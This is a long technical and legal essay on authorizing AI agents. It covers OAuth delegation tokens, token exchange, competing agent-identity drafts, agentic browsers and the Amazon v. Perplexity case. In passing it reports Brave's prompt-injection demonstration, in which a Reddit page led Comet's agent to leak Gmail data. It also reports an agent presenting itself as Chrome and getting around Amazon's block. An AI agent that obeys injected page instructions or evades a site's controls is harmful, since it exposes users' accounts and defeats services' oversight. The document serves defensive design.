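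Employees also lose the choice of whether to connect a tool. The maintainers advertise that an employee's tools are connected the first time she logs in. Most people would probably accept the employer's authority over an invoicing account, but a work calendar or mailbox may contain medical appointments or private messages. Ana gets no notice during the flow that an assistant can now read them. invoices.example may even use the email address in the ID-JAG to create an account for an employee who has never used the service. An employer could partly address this objection by telling staff about each connection and letting them decline those that expose personal data.

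Consumers gain little so far. Parecki and colleagues want the method to work outside companies as well, and give the example of an email program that gets access to a separate calendar service without another login. The two services would still need to trust the same identity provider. More importantly, no administrator is entitled to decide for Ana when she uses her private account. An identity provider could make the connection, but it would first have to ask her, so she would see the consent page on its site instead of at invoices.example.

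## Recording who acts for whom

Whether Ana or her employer approved the connection, invoices.example later receives requests and has to work out who is behind each one. That depends on what the authorization server put in the access token. In the decoded token below, the service sees only Ana:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://invoices.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example/mcp",
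  "scope": "invoices.read drafts.write",
  "iat": 1796644800,
  "exp": 1796648400,
  "jti": "t-5501"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Ana's account, and `jti` is the token's serial number. The authorization server could instead add an actor (`act`), the party that uses the token on her behalf:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://invoices.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example/mcp",
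  "scope": "invoices.read drafts.write",
  "iat": 1796644800,
  "exp": 1796648400,
  "jti": "t-5502",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json" }
}
```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard that defines `act`, calls these arrangements impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the service can't distinguish the assistant from Ana within the rights the token covers. Those rights can still be narrow, and here they end after an hour. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and acts as her representative.

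| | Impersonation token | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | "ana-7731 changed draft 52 at 03:04." If Ana denies it, the service can't tell whether she or the assistant did it. | "assistant.example changed draft 52 for ana-7731 at 03:04." |
| Fraud check | Rapid requests at night from a data centre look like a stolen account. | The service can expect this pattern from the assistant and still treat it as suspicious in Ana's own sessions. |
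| Revocation | The service can cancel this token or all of Ana's access. To find the assistant's other tokens, it needs a separate record of who received them. | The service can refuse every token with this actor and leave Ana's own logins alone. |

Most OAuth tokens carry more information than the impersonation token above. The usual JWT format for access tokens includes a `client_id`. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's identifier there and the user's in `sub`. For an assistant that works alone, this gives the log the same two identities as `act` would. The `act` field is more useful when the program that acts isn't the OAuth client, for example when it is one of several agents at assistant.example or belongs to another company.

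Besides the two identities, Kasselman and colleagues require each log entry to include the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, an identifier that links related requests, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation and its cause. Any tampering with the log must be detectable. Services should record a token's serial number or hash instead of the token itself, because anyone who reads the log could use an unexpired bearer token recorded there.

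Even a complete entry doesn't show that Ana wanted draft 52 changed, since a misled assistant leaves the same one.

### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the MCP server at invoices.example has to fetch an old invoice from a separate archive. It must not forward the assistant's token, because that token is only for the MCP server. With token exchange, it can trade the token for one that works at the archive:

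1. The assistant calls the MCP server with Ana's delegation token.
2. The MCP server sends this token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and asks for access to the archive.
3. The authorization server validates the token and checks whether its policy allows the MCP server to act for Ana there.
4. If so, it issues a new token for the archive. In the example from Jones and colleagues, such a token lasts one minute.
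5. The MCP server calls the archive with the new token.

The request in step 2 looks like this, without the encoding that a real request needs:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example
Authorization: (the MCP server's own credentials)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://archive.invoices.example/api
&scope=archive.read
&subject_token=(the token from the assistant)
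&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(a token that identifies the MCP server)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
```

The `subject_token` represents the person for whom the request is made, and the optional `actor_token` represents the party that will act. Descope, a vendor of login software, explains that a request with only a subject token produces impersonation, since it contains no actor to record. But sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to include both parties in the token it issues. Developers who want the assistant to appear in their logs should therefore inspect the tokens their server issues.

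The original token can also contain a `may_act` field that lists who may act for Ana. If it lists only the MCP server, the authorization server can refuse an exchange by anyone else. This check is useful because the standard lets operators accept exchange requests without client authentication, which allows a thief to exchange one stolen token for several others.

An exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Ana cancels the assistant's access, the archive token continues to work unless the operator has built a way to cancel both. This hardly matters when the archive token lasts one minute, but it matters more if the authorization server also issues a refresh token, which the standard allows for work that continues while the user is away.

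For calls between a service's internal parts, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a transaction token, which covers a single transaction and can include details such as a payment amount. An attacker who finds one in a crash report can't use it to start another payment or raise the amount.

### Handing part of the job to a second agent

Ana now asks the assistant whether she has paid any Nordpapier bill twice. The assistant passes the question to a specialist agent at reconcile.example, which another company runs. If it also passed on its own token, the specialist could write drafts in Ana's account, and the log would attribute them to the assistant. Instead, it requests an exchange with its own token as the subject token and a token from the specialist as the actor token. The result might be:

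```json
{
  "iss": "https://invoices.example",
  "sub": "ana-7731",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "iat": 1796644800,
  "exp": 1796645400,
  "jti": "t-5503",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://reconcile.example/agent.json",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the nested `act` identifies the agent that handed over the work. The specialist can read invoices for ten minutes and can't write anything. With a structured permission, the authorization server could also limit the specialist to invoices from Nordpapier. If the MCP server needs the archive to answer the specialist, it can exchange this token for one that covers a single invoice for one minute.

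No agent should be able to pass on more than it has. If $P_i$ is the set of permitted actions after $i$ hand-offs and $t_i$ is the expiry time, every further hand-off should satisfy

$$P_{i+1} \subseteq P_i \quad \text{and} \quad t_{i+1} \le t_i$$

Jones and colleagues mention narrower tokens as a possibility, but they leave the contents of the new token to the authorization server, so the server's operator has to enforce both conditions. Spending limits also need a running total that all the agents share.

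The archive, the last service in the chain, can verify that the authorization server signed the token, that the token hasn't expired and that it is meant for the archive. It can read the list of actors, but it relies on the authorization server for the list's accuracy. The token doesn't prove that assistant.example agreed to the hand-off or that Ana knew of reconcile.example. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the current actor and treat earlier actors as informational.

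*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the last service more evidence. The agent that hands over work signs a record of the hand-off. The authorization server checks that the new permissions are a subset of the old ones and adds its own signature. The token contains both signatures and a reference to the user's original confirmation. The last service can then verify that the assistant agreed to the hand-off, and the assistant can't widen the permissions by itself. The subset check is easy for a list of scopes but harder here, because the permissions are small programs written in Rego, a policy language. The signatures also don't limit what reconcile.example does with an invoice after reading it.

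McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, or to classify actors by the kind of entity they are. When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, a service may find an agent's identifier in `act` in one company's tokens and in `client_id` in another's.

Some designers doubt that the last service should receive the chain of agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a proposed replacement for OAuth, removed the `act` field, which recorded the chain in earlier versions. Hardt argues that the last service can already identify its immediate caller, has no relationship with the earlier agents and can't evaluate them. The chain also reveals which tools the user has. He would keep the chain on a server that represents the user.

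This argument is persuasive for access decisions, and it fits the rule that earlier actors are listed only for information. It is less convincing for investigations. If attackers break into assistant.example, the operators of invoices.example will want to find every request that began there, including those that arrived through reconcile.example. Without the chain in their own logs, they would have to ask the server of each affected user.

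### Naming the agent on the consent page

The consent page Ana saw identifies only assistant.example, so it covers both her bookkeeping agent and her travel agent there. Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed adding the particular agent to the consent request. The first version called the new parameters `requested_agent` and `agent_token`. In a later version, Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, renamed them `requested_actor` and `actor_token`. With the newer names, the process works like this:

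1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with the usual parameters and `requested_actor=bookkeeper`.
2. The authorization server checks that it recognizes this agent, then shows Ana the client, the agent and the permissions.
3. After she approves, it issues a code for this combination of user, client and agent.
4. The assistant's server redeems the code with the PKCE verifier and an `actor_token`, a credential that identifies the bookkeeping agent.
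5. The authorization server issues an access token only if the agent in that credential is the one Ana approved.

The access token identifies Ana in `sub`, the client in `azp`, and the agent in `act`. The travel agent can't use a code that Ana approved for the bookkeeper, and invoices.example can tell the two agents apart in its logs. In the later version, a service can also start the process by rejecting a call, so Ana sees the request when the agent needs access.

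Senarath doesn't specify how an agent gets its credential or how the authorization server recognizes the agent, though he suggests that the server might check an internal registry. That works inside one company. But invoices.example has no record of `bookkeeper`, so it would have to trust assistant.example to vouch for the agent, and a dishonest vendor could give the same credential to any agent. The benefit to Ana is also modest, since the vendor chose the name she sees.

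The proposal appears to have been abandoned. Its last known version dates from 25 August 2025, so it would have expired in February 2026. The OAuth working group doesn't seem to have adopted it, as its name lacks the `draft-ietf` prefix that adopted drafts have. The idea of recording the agent in `act` has continued beyond this proposal, and Liu and colleagues also use it.

### Authenticated delegation and the drafts that followed

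The case for such records goes back to January 2025, when South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argued in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. They proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with a signed credential that describes the agent, its user and its limits.

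The impersonation token fails this standard because it doesn't show that an agent is involved. The delegation token identifies an actor, but the service needs more information to distinguish an AI agent from, say, an accountant's ordinary software. Senarath's sample token provides this in an extra field with the value `APPLICATION_AGENT`.

South and colleagues mainly argue that the usual limits on agents are one-sided. A user can put restrictions in a prompt, and a vendor can block certain tools, but neither limit is visible to the service. In one of their examples, a diagnostic agent logs in to a medical portal with a physician's credentials. The agent can't process video, but the portal treats it as a physician and gives it a record that includes a video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the portal had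 received a description of the agent's limits, it could have asked a person to review the video.

Many of the later drafts address the same problem, but it is unclear whether South and colleagues influenced them. Neither Senarath nor Rosenberg and White cite South and colleagues, and the `act` field had already existed for years. The number of proposals grew quickly. In May 2025, *AAuth* (White, 2025) proposed a way for agents with long-lived identities to request a user's consent, and the first version of Senarath's draft appeared the same month. By June 2026, the OAuth working group was discussing how to choose among the AI drafts because there was "too much for one person to read" (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026).

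### Four proposals

The proposals differ most in how much of OAuth they keep:

| Proposal | What identifies the agent | Where the user consents | What existing services must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | A workload identifier, in the token's `client_id` | On the service's ordinary consent page, or on a phone during the task | Accept short-lived agent credentials and keep fuller logs |
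| Integration framework (Liu and colleagues) | A workload identifier, in `act` | On a page of the service's authorization server | Evaluate Rego policies, sign records of consent and verify delegation chains |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Ordinary OAuth client credentials | There is no consent page in the basic flow; the user gives personal details by phone or text | Match personal details to accounts and support a new kind of token request |
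| AAuth (Hardt) | An identifier such as `aauth:bookkeeper@assistant.example`, with a signing key | At a server the user has chosen, or on the service's own page | Verify a signature on each request and, for some kinds of access, accept consent from the user's server |

In the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program such as a service in a data centre. Companies already give workloads identifiers and short-lived keys, and an agent can use these as its OAuth credentials. The user approves access through the ordinary authorization code flow. Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "Allow" in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization until the service's authorization server has confirmed it, for example with a CIBA prompt on the user's phone.

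Liu and colleagues also build on OAuth but require more of services. The agent's request contains a policy, such as permission to add items to a shopping cart up to a total of 50 dollars. The authorization server shows the user what the policy means, then signs a record of the text it displayed, the button the user clicked and the time. The access token contains the policy and the record, and the service checks each call against the policy. In a dispute, the company could show what its page displayed, but not that the user read it. A service couldn't build all of this from finished standards. Liu and colleagues write that they define no new protocol mechanisms, but four of the six specifications they combine are companion drafts they developed alongside the framework.

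*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) covers the narrower case of a company's own customer support agent, which people reach by phone or text message. The caller has no browser in which to see a consent page. Such bots have traditionally used one powerful account that can access every customer's data. If a language model confuses two patients, or a caller tricks it into making a transfer, the account's permissions won't stop the mistake. *AAuth* proposes that the agent collect details such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. If the details match, the authorization server issues a token for that one customer. A human employee has to approve riskier access.

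The protection against the model's own errors depends on most wrong combinations matching nobody. Suppose a company has a million customers, of whom 500 share the caller's name, and the model replaces the caller's date of birth with a random one from the past 70 years or so. The chance that the result matches a different customer is roughly

$$500 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{25{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

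or two in a million. The first fraction is the chance that another customer has the same last four digits, and the second is the chance of hitting that customer's date of birth. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who has bought the victim's details from an earlier data breach, since he gets a match every time. The scheme would still be an improvement on an account with access to everyone, but it gives only weak evidence of who is calling.

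Hardt's AAuth shares only the name. He is also the first-named author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, so he isn't proposing a replacement as an outsider. In his design, the agent has a signing key and an identifier under its vendor's domain, and it signs every request. A service can start by granting access on the basis of the agent's identity alone. When a service needs the user's consent and has no policy server of its own, the process works like this:

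1. The assistant asks Ana's person server, a server she has chosen to represent her, for a token that identifies her to invoices.example.
2. It presents this token to invoices.example and asks to read invoices.
3. invoices.example replies with a signed description of the access the assistant needs.
4. The assistant takes the description to the person server, which gets Ana's consent and issues an authorization token.
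5. The assistant uses this token at invoices.example and signs its requests with its own key.

Ana would make her decisions in one place instead of on a different page at each service. The person server can also keep a log of a whole task, which Hardt calls a mission, and compare each new request with what she wanted done. But invoices.example has to trust statements from a server it may never have dealt with.

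When access goes through the person server, the tokens that invoices.example reads don't contain the agent's identifier. Hardt left it out so that Ana can switch to another assistant without losing her relationship with the service. invoices.example receives Ana's identity and a key, so it can distinguish her assistant's requests from others, but it can't refuse assistant.example by name. An ordinary OAuth token with a `client_id` is more useful for refusing a specific agent.

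### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Hardt's strongest argument is that the person server is better placed than the service to evaluate a request. A service can check whether an agent has permission to book flights, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. The person server has the task description, the agent's reasons and the history of its requests, and it can prompt the user. Hardt doubts that detailed permissions can replace this context, because every service and its clients would need a shared definition of each field. He cites User-Managed Access, an earlier attempt at sharing across organizations, which stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant.

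Hardt's technical objections to OAuth are weaker than they were. He writes that OAuth clients have no identity beyond each authorization server, and cites MCP's reliance on DCR as evidence. But MCP deprecated DCR in July, and with CIMD the assistant has one identifier that works everywhere. He also objects to bearer tokens, but OAuth can already tie tokens to a key with DPoP. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the working group spent a September meeting on a proposal to protect OAuth tokens with signed HTTP requests, the technique Hardt uses.

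Lombardo, a co-author of AIMS, makes the best case for extending OAuth in *Assembly Required*: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He argues that new agent proposals kept reinventing token formats and credentials that companies already use on a very large scale. For instance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let workloads log in to their platforms with short-lived credentials instead of fixed API keys. Services can adopt such parts without replacing their login systems, and engineers already know many of the ways those systems fail.

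Existing standards leave some gaps. Lombardo acknowledges that CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task, because the client has to start the process. A new draft, OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, lets the service start it by sending a signed challenge that describes the operation, similar to the signed description in Hardt's design. Hardt considers having the service sign what is being requested to be a change to OAuth's core assumptions, but OAuth contributors propose it in this draft as an extension.

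So the technical gap between the camps is narrowing, and they now disagree mostly about who should represent the user. For Ana's assistant, extending OAuth is the better choice for now. invoices.example already has an authorization server and needs to identify which vendor is calling, and AIMS lets it keep using that server and identify the vendor. Hardt's approach would become more attractive if people used many agents across many services, since separate consent pages can't show the whole task. But it needs person servers that users choose and services trust, and a service gains little from supporting these servers until its customers have them.

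The standards bodies haven't settled on a single approach. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with workload identity, had adopted AIMS by September 2026, and a working group version replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original draft. Adoption means the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it. Hardt's AAuth reached version 11 that month but was still an individual draft. Liu and colleagues' framework was also an individual draft, in its first version from July. Rosenberg and White last revised their draft in October 2025, with part of the token request marked as unfinished, and it expired in April 2026.

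*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the IETF 127 meeting in November, describes Hardt's AAuth as an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect and CIBA. Supporters of a new protocol therefore have a second place to develop it, while AIMS continues at the IETF. A service that builds its logs now should store the user, the client and any separate agent in its own fields, which it can fill from `client_id`, `act` or whatever replaces them.

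## Agents that use the user's own logged-in browser session

A service can't record a client or an agent in its logs if the agent works through the website. Suppose Ana is logged in to invoices.example and tells an agent in her browser to find her unpaid invoices. The agent opens the page, and the service receives this request (shortened):

```
GET /invoices?status=unpaid HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example
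Cookie: session=(Ana's session)
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (...) Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
```

The cookie is a string that invoices.example stored in Ana's browser when she logged in, and the browser attaches it to every request to the site. The agent's request looks the same as if Ana had clicked the link herself. It has no `client_id`, so the service has no client to check, and no consent page appears because the agent never starts an OAuth flow. The agent is impersonating Ana, with no token to limit its access. Ana gave her permission to the browser's vendor, and invoices.example has no record of it.

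The agent can do whatever the website lets Ana do. A service can leave dangerous functions out of its MCP server, but its website has to let her change her bank details, add users and close the account. The agent can also act on other services where she is logged in. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user asked for a summary of a Reddit page that contained a prompt injection, and the attacker obtained email from the user's Gmail account. An access token for Reddit wouldn't have worked at Gmail, but the browser was logged in to both.

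### A browser on Ana's laptop, or on the vendor's servers

An agentic browser adds a program called a harness to an ordinary browser. The harness passes page contents to a language model, usually on the vendor's servers, and carries out the clicks and typing that the model requests. According to Educated Guesswork, the agent's power depends on how much of the user's browsing context it shares, including cookies, saved passwords and locally stored data. An agent that shares all of this is "basically the user", while one that shares none of it is like any other visitor to the site. The browser attaches the cookies to its requests, so the model doesn't need to receive them.

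The vendor can also run the whole browser on its own servers. Ana then watches it through a window on her screen and logs in there, or gives the vendor her password to use when needed.

| | Agent in Ana's own browser | Remote browser on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the session lives | In the browser's storage on her laptop | In a browser profile on the vendor's servers |
| What the vendor receives | Page contents or screenshots, but not necessarily cookies or passwords | Page contents, the session cookie and perhaps a stored password |
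| What network address the site records | Ana's home or office | Usually the vendor's data centre |
| What else may reveal the agent | The speed and pattern of its clicks, or a declared name | The same, and possibly a signature made with the vendor's key |
| What happens when her laptop is off | The agent stops | The agent can continue |

A site can notice a remote browser more easily, but activity from an unfamiliar data-centre address also looks like account theft. An agent in Ana's own browser causes fewer false alarms because its activity looks like her ordinary use.

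Amazon objects that Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says that what users share goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. The two accounts can both be true, because ordinary code can fill in a password that the model never reads, but the password is still stored outside the user's control.

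### Declaring a name

The simplest substitute for a `client_id` is the user-agent string, the line in the request that describes the browser. A vendor can add its agent's name to this string. But any program can send any string, so this identifies only agents whose vendors choose to disclose them.

Browsers have long misdescribed themselves. Educated Guesswork points out that the Chrome string above also contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. Many websites read the string and switch off features for browsers they don't recognize, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string unchanged, and Brave often does something similar. A vendor whose agent sends Chrome's string may therefore be trying to hide the agent from websites, or may only want pages to load properly.

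### One signed request

A signature is harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures, published as RFC 9421 in 2024, is a standard for signing selected parts of a web request. An IETF working group is building on it to let automated programs identify themselves to websites, under the name Web Bot Auth. If assistant.example ran a remote browser for Ana, a signed request might look like this (the syntax may still change):

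```
GET /invoices?status=unpaid HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example
Cookie: session=(Ana's session)
Signature-Agent: "https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796731200;expires=1796731260;
    keyid="kP7d-example-only";alg="ed25519";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature):
```

`Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed, which here is the site's hostname (`@authority`) and the address of the agent's operator. The signature is valid for one minute, and the tag prevents anyone from reusing a signature that the operator made for another purpose.

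invoices.example checks the request like this:

1. It fetches the operator's public keys from a fixed path on assistant.example, with the same precautions as for any address that a stranger supplies.
2. It picks the key that matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the text that the agent signed:

```
"@authority": invoices.example
"signature-agent": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent");created=1796731200;expires=1796731260;keyid="kP7d-example-only";alg="ed25519";tag="web-bot-auth"
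```

4. It verifies the signature over this text and checks that the minute hasn't passed.

If everything matches, the request came from a program with access to assistant.example's key, or from someone who copied the headers within that minute. A one-time value in the signature would let the service detect copies.

The signature identifies the operator but doesn't prove that Ana agreed to anything. It doesn't cover her cookie, so a thief who runs a stolen session through assistant.example's browser would send requests with equally valid signatures. RFC 9421 lets the operator sign the cookie too, which would tie the signature to one session. The signature still wouldn't show what Ana asked for, or whether she allowed the agent to read invoices but not pay them.

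Request signing suits remote browsers best. OpenAI's 2025 documentation describes signatures on requests from ChatGPT agent, which uses a browser on OpenAI's servers. A browser on Ana's laptop can't safely store the vendor's private key, just as a desktop OAuth client can't. If the vendor's server signed each request instead, the vendor would learn every site where the agent needs a signature.

### What products offer instead of scopes

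Since the service grants no scopes, any limits have to come from the browser's vendor. When Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it said users could grant or withdraw the agent's permissions for each website. The agent also asked before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from some types of site, including financial services.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asked before purchases and gave the user control of its remote browser for logins. OpenAI said it didn't collect what users typed while they had control. Its Atlas browser, released that October, could run the agent in a logged-out mode. Google added a browsing agent to Chrome in January 2026. The agent paused before purchases and social media posts, and could sign in with saved passwords if the user allowed it. According to Perplexity's appeal brief,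 as quoted in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, the assistant in its Comet browser can't log in to Amazon by itself, and purchases need an extra manual authorization.

| Control | Nearest equivalent in OAuth | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for a website | A scope such as `account.full` | Everything Ana can do on that site |
| Confirmation before a purchase | Approval of a single action | Harmful actions that aren't purchases, such as changing a bank account |
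| Handing the login back to the user | The login at the authorization server | Everything the agent does after the login |
| Logged-out mode | No grant at all | Nothing in Ana's account, but the agent can't do her bookkeeping |

A permission for each website limits the damage from an attack like Brave's, because an agent that may use only invoices.example can't open Gmail. But it doesn't separate reading from paying on a permitted site. Asking the user to confirm payments can partly address this, but users get approval fatigue, and the software has to recognize which button makes a payment. On an unfamiliar website, that button may be labelled "Continue".

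As with other client-side prompts, the service can't check these controls, and users can do little to check them either. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. The case is new, so its claims are only allegations.

invoices.example can add limits that don't depend on the vendor. It could require a passkey with Ana's fingerprint before it changes bank details or pays a new supplier. An agent can click "Confirm", but it can't supply her finger. The site could also let Ana create a second login with a bookkeeper's role, which can read invoices and write drafts but can't pay. If the agent uses that login, the service enforces the limit and the log separates the agent's work from hers. Many business services already have such roles for human staff. Consumer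 shops usually don't, so a shopping agent has the customer's full account or nothing.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal dispute over whether an agent must identify itself concerns Perplexity's Comet browser. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of how the dispute began. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for its users through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store unless the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to change this, so Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

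Amazon argues that a business acting for customers in someone else's store should do so openly, and that the store may decide whether to take part. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. Amazon also argues that Comet is a security risk because it is vulnerable to prompt injection and because Amazon can't monitor or restrict an agent that it can't distinguish from a customer. Finally, Amazon objects to the shopping experience. Kaba complains that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add products to a delivery that was already planned.

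Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. In its view, a customer may shop at Amazon with software of her choice, so she needs no further permission when that software includes an assistant. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Perplexity also said credentials stay on the user's device and that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads". In its appeal brief, Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's own expert had found no direct requests from Perplexity's servers to Amazon, and that Amazon had acknowledged Perplexity isn't a party to the store's Conditions of Use, which bind only customers.

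The argument over whether agents should identify themselves is partly about whether sites can block them. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and also restrict them to the public parts of the site. An agent that followed both rules couldn't buy anything using a customer's account, so Perplexity couldn't both identify its agent and keep its product working at Amazon unless it negotiated an exception.

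Educated Guesswork objects that Amazon's reasoning would reach well beyond AI. A site could forbid ad blockers in its terms, then sue a browser company whose built-in blocker didn't identify itself. On this view, a browser is the user's agent and should show a site the way the user prefers, even if that means hiding the sponsored products in Amazon's search results. This is a good answer to the complaint about the shopping experience, since a customer who installs Comet has chosen a different one. The comparison with ad blockers is less convincing on security, because an attacker could trick an AI agent into sending them a customer's purchases, which an ad blocker can't do.

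### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so an important question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops there.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. Mondaq reports that she barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company was liable for continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

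At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Amazon's lawyer argued that everything stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut, so the user can't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that this connection isn't essential, because Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and that Amazon would hardly be happier with that.

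On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the facts that the judges relied on. Comet runs on the user's machine, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The judges held that this exchange doesn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the user who accesses Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

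The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and the facts before them. They didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users. If Ana is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one breaking its terms, perhaps without having read them.

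MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court denied Amazon's request for reconsideration on 10 September. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the latest major step as of early December 2026. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. The contract claims are also difficult, because Perplexity never accepted the Conditions of Use as a customer would. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity made its 2024 promise, that might partly make up for this.

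So Perplexity is currently allowed to operate Comet on Amazon. The August ruling gives Amazon no general right under hacking law to make a local browser agent identify itself, but it also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate its terms. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

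The ruling is of limited help to vendors of remote browsers. Comet's requests to Amazon come from the customer's computer, while a remote browser's requests come from the vendor's machines, which looks more like *Power Ventures*. A court might still treat the user as the one in control, but the vendor couldn't rely on the fact that mattered most in August, that the requests came from the customer's computer. The distinction is technically fragile. Educated Guesswork notes that a vendor could send its own commands through a browser on the user's machine, for purposes the user never requested, and the traffic would still come from the user's address.

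### Whether identifying the agent exposes its user

Some people object to identifying agents because of what it could reveal about the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent*, warns that agent identifiers could let different services link a person's activities. An agent's requests can also reveal more than ordinary browsing. Looking at airline websites reveals an interest in flying, but an instruction to find a flight that suits a user's medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer's knowledge also reveals the condition and the job search.

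Flanagan also offers the partial reply that identifying the software needn't identify the person. A service can verify that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. The signature in the example fits this approach because it contains the operator's address and nothing about Ana. If assistant.example has two million users and signs for all of them with the same key, a service can tell from the signature alone only that the visitor is one of those two million.

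This protection depends on how many users share the agent's signing key. If Ana runs an open-source agent on her own domain and is its only user, its signature becomes a permanent identifier for her on every site she visits. A separate key for each user or each copy of the program would have the same effect. Services can track a user more easily when they can identify her agent more precisely, so letting them distinguish Ana's bookkeeping agent from her travel agent would reduce her privacy.

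When Ana is logged in, invoices.example has already identified her, so the signature adds only that she uses an agent and whose agent it is. Even that can be sensitive. Some people use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and a site that identifies agents could guess that they have a disability or shut them out. A service can guard its riskiest actions with a passkey whether or not it recognizes the agent. So although Amazon's supporters could argue that a store can't protect accounts from agents it can't recognize, this security argument justifies less identification than Amazon demands.

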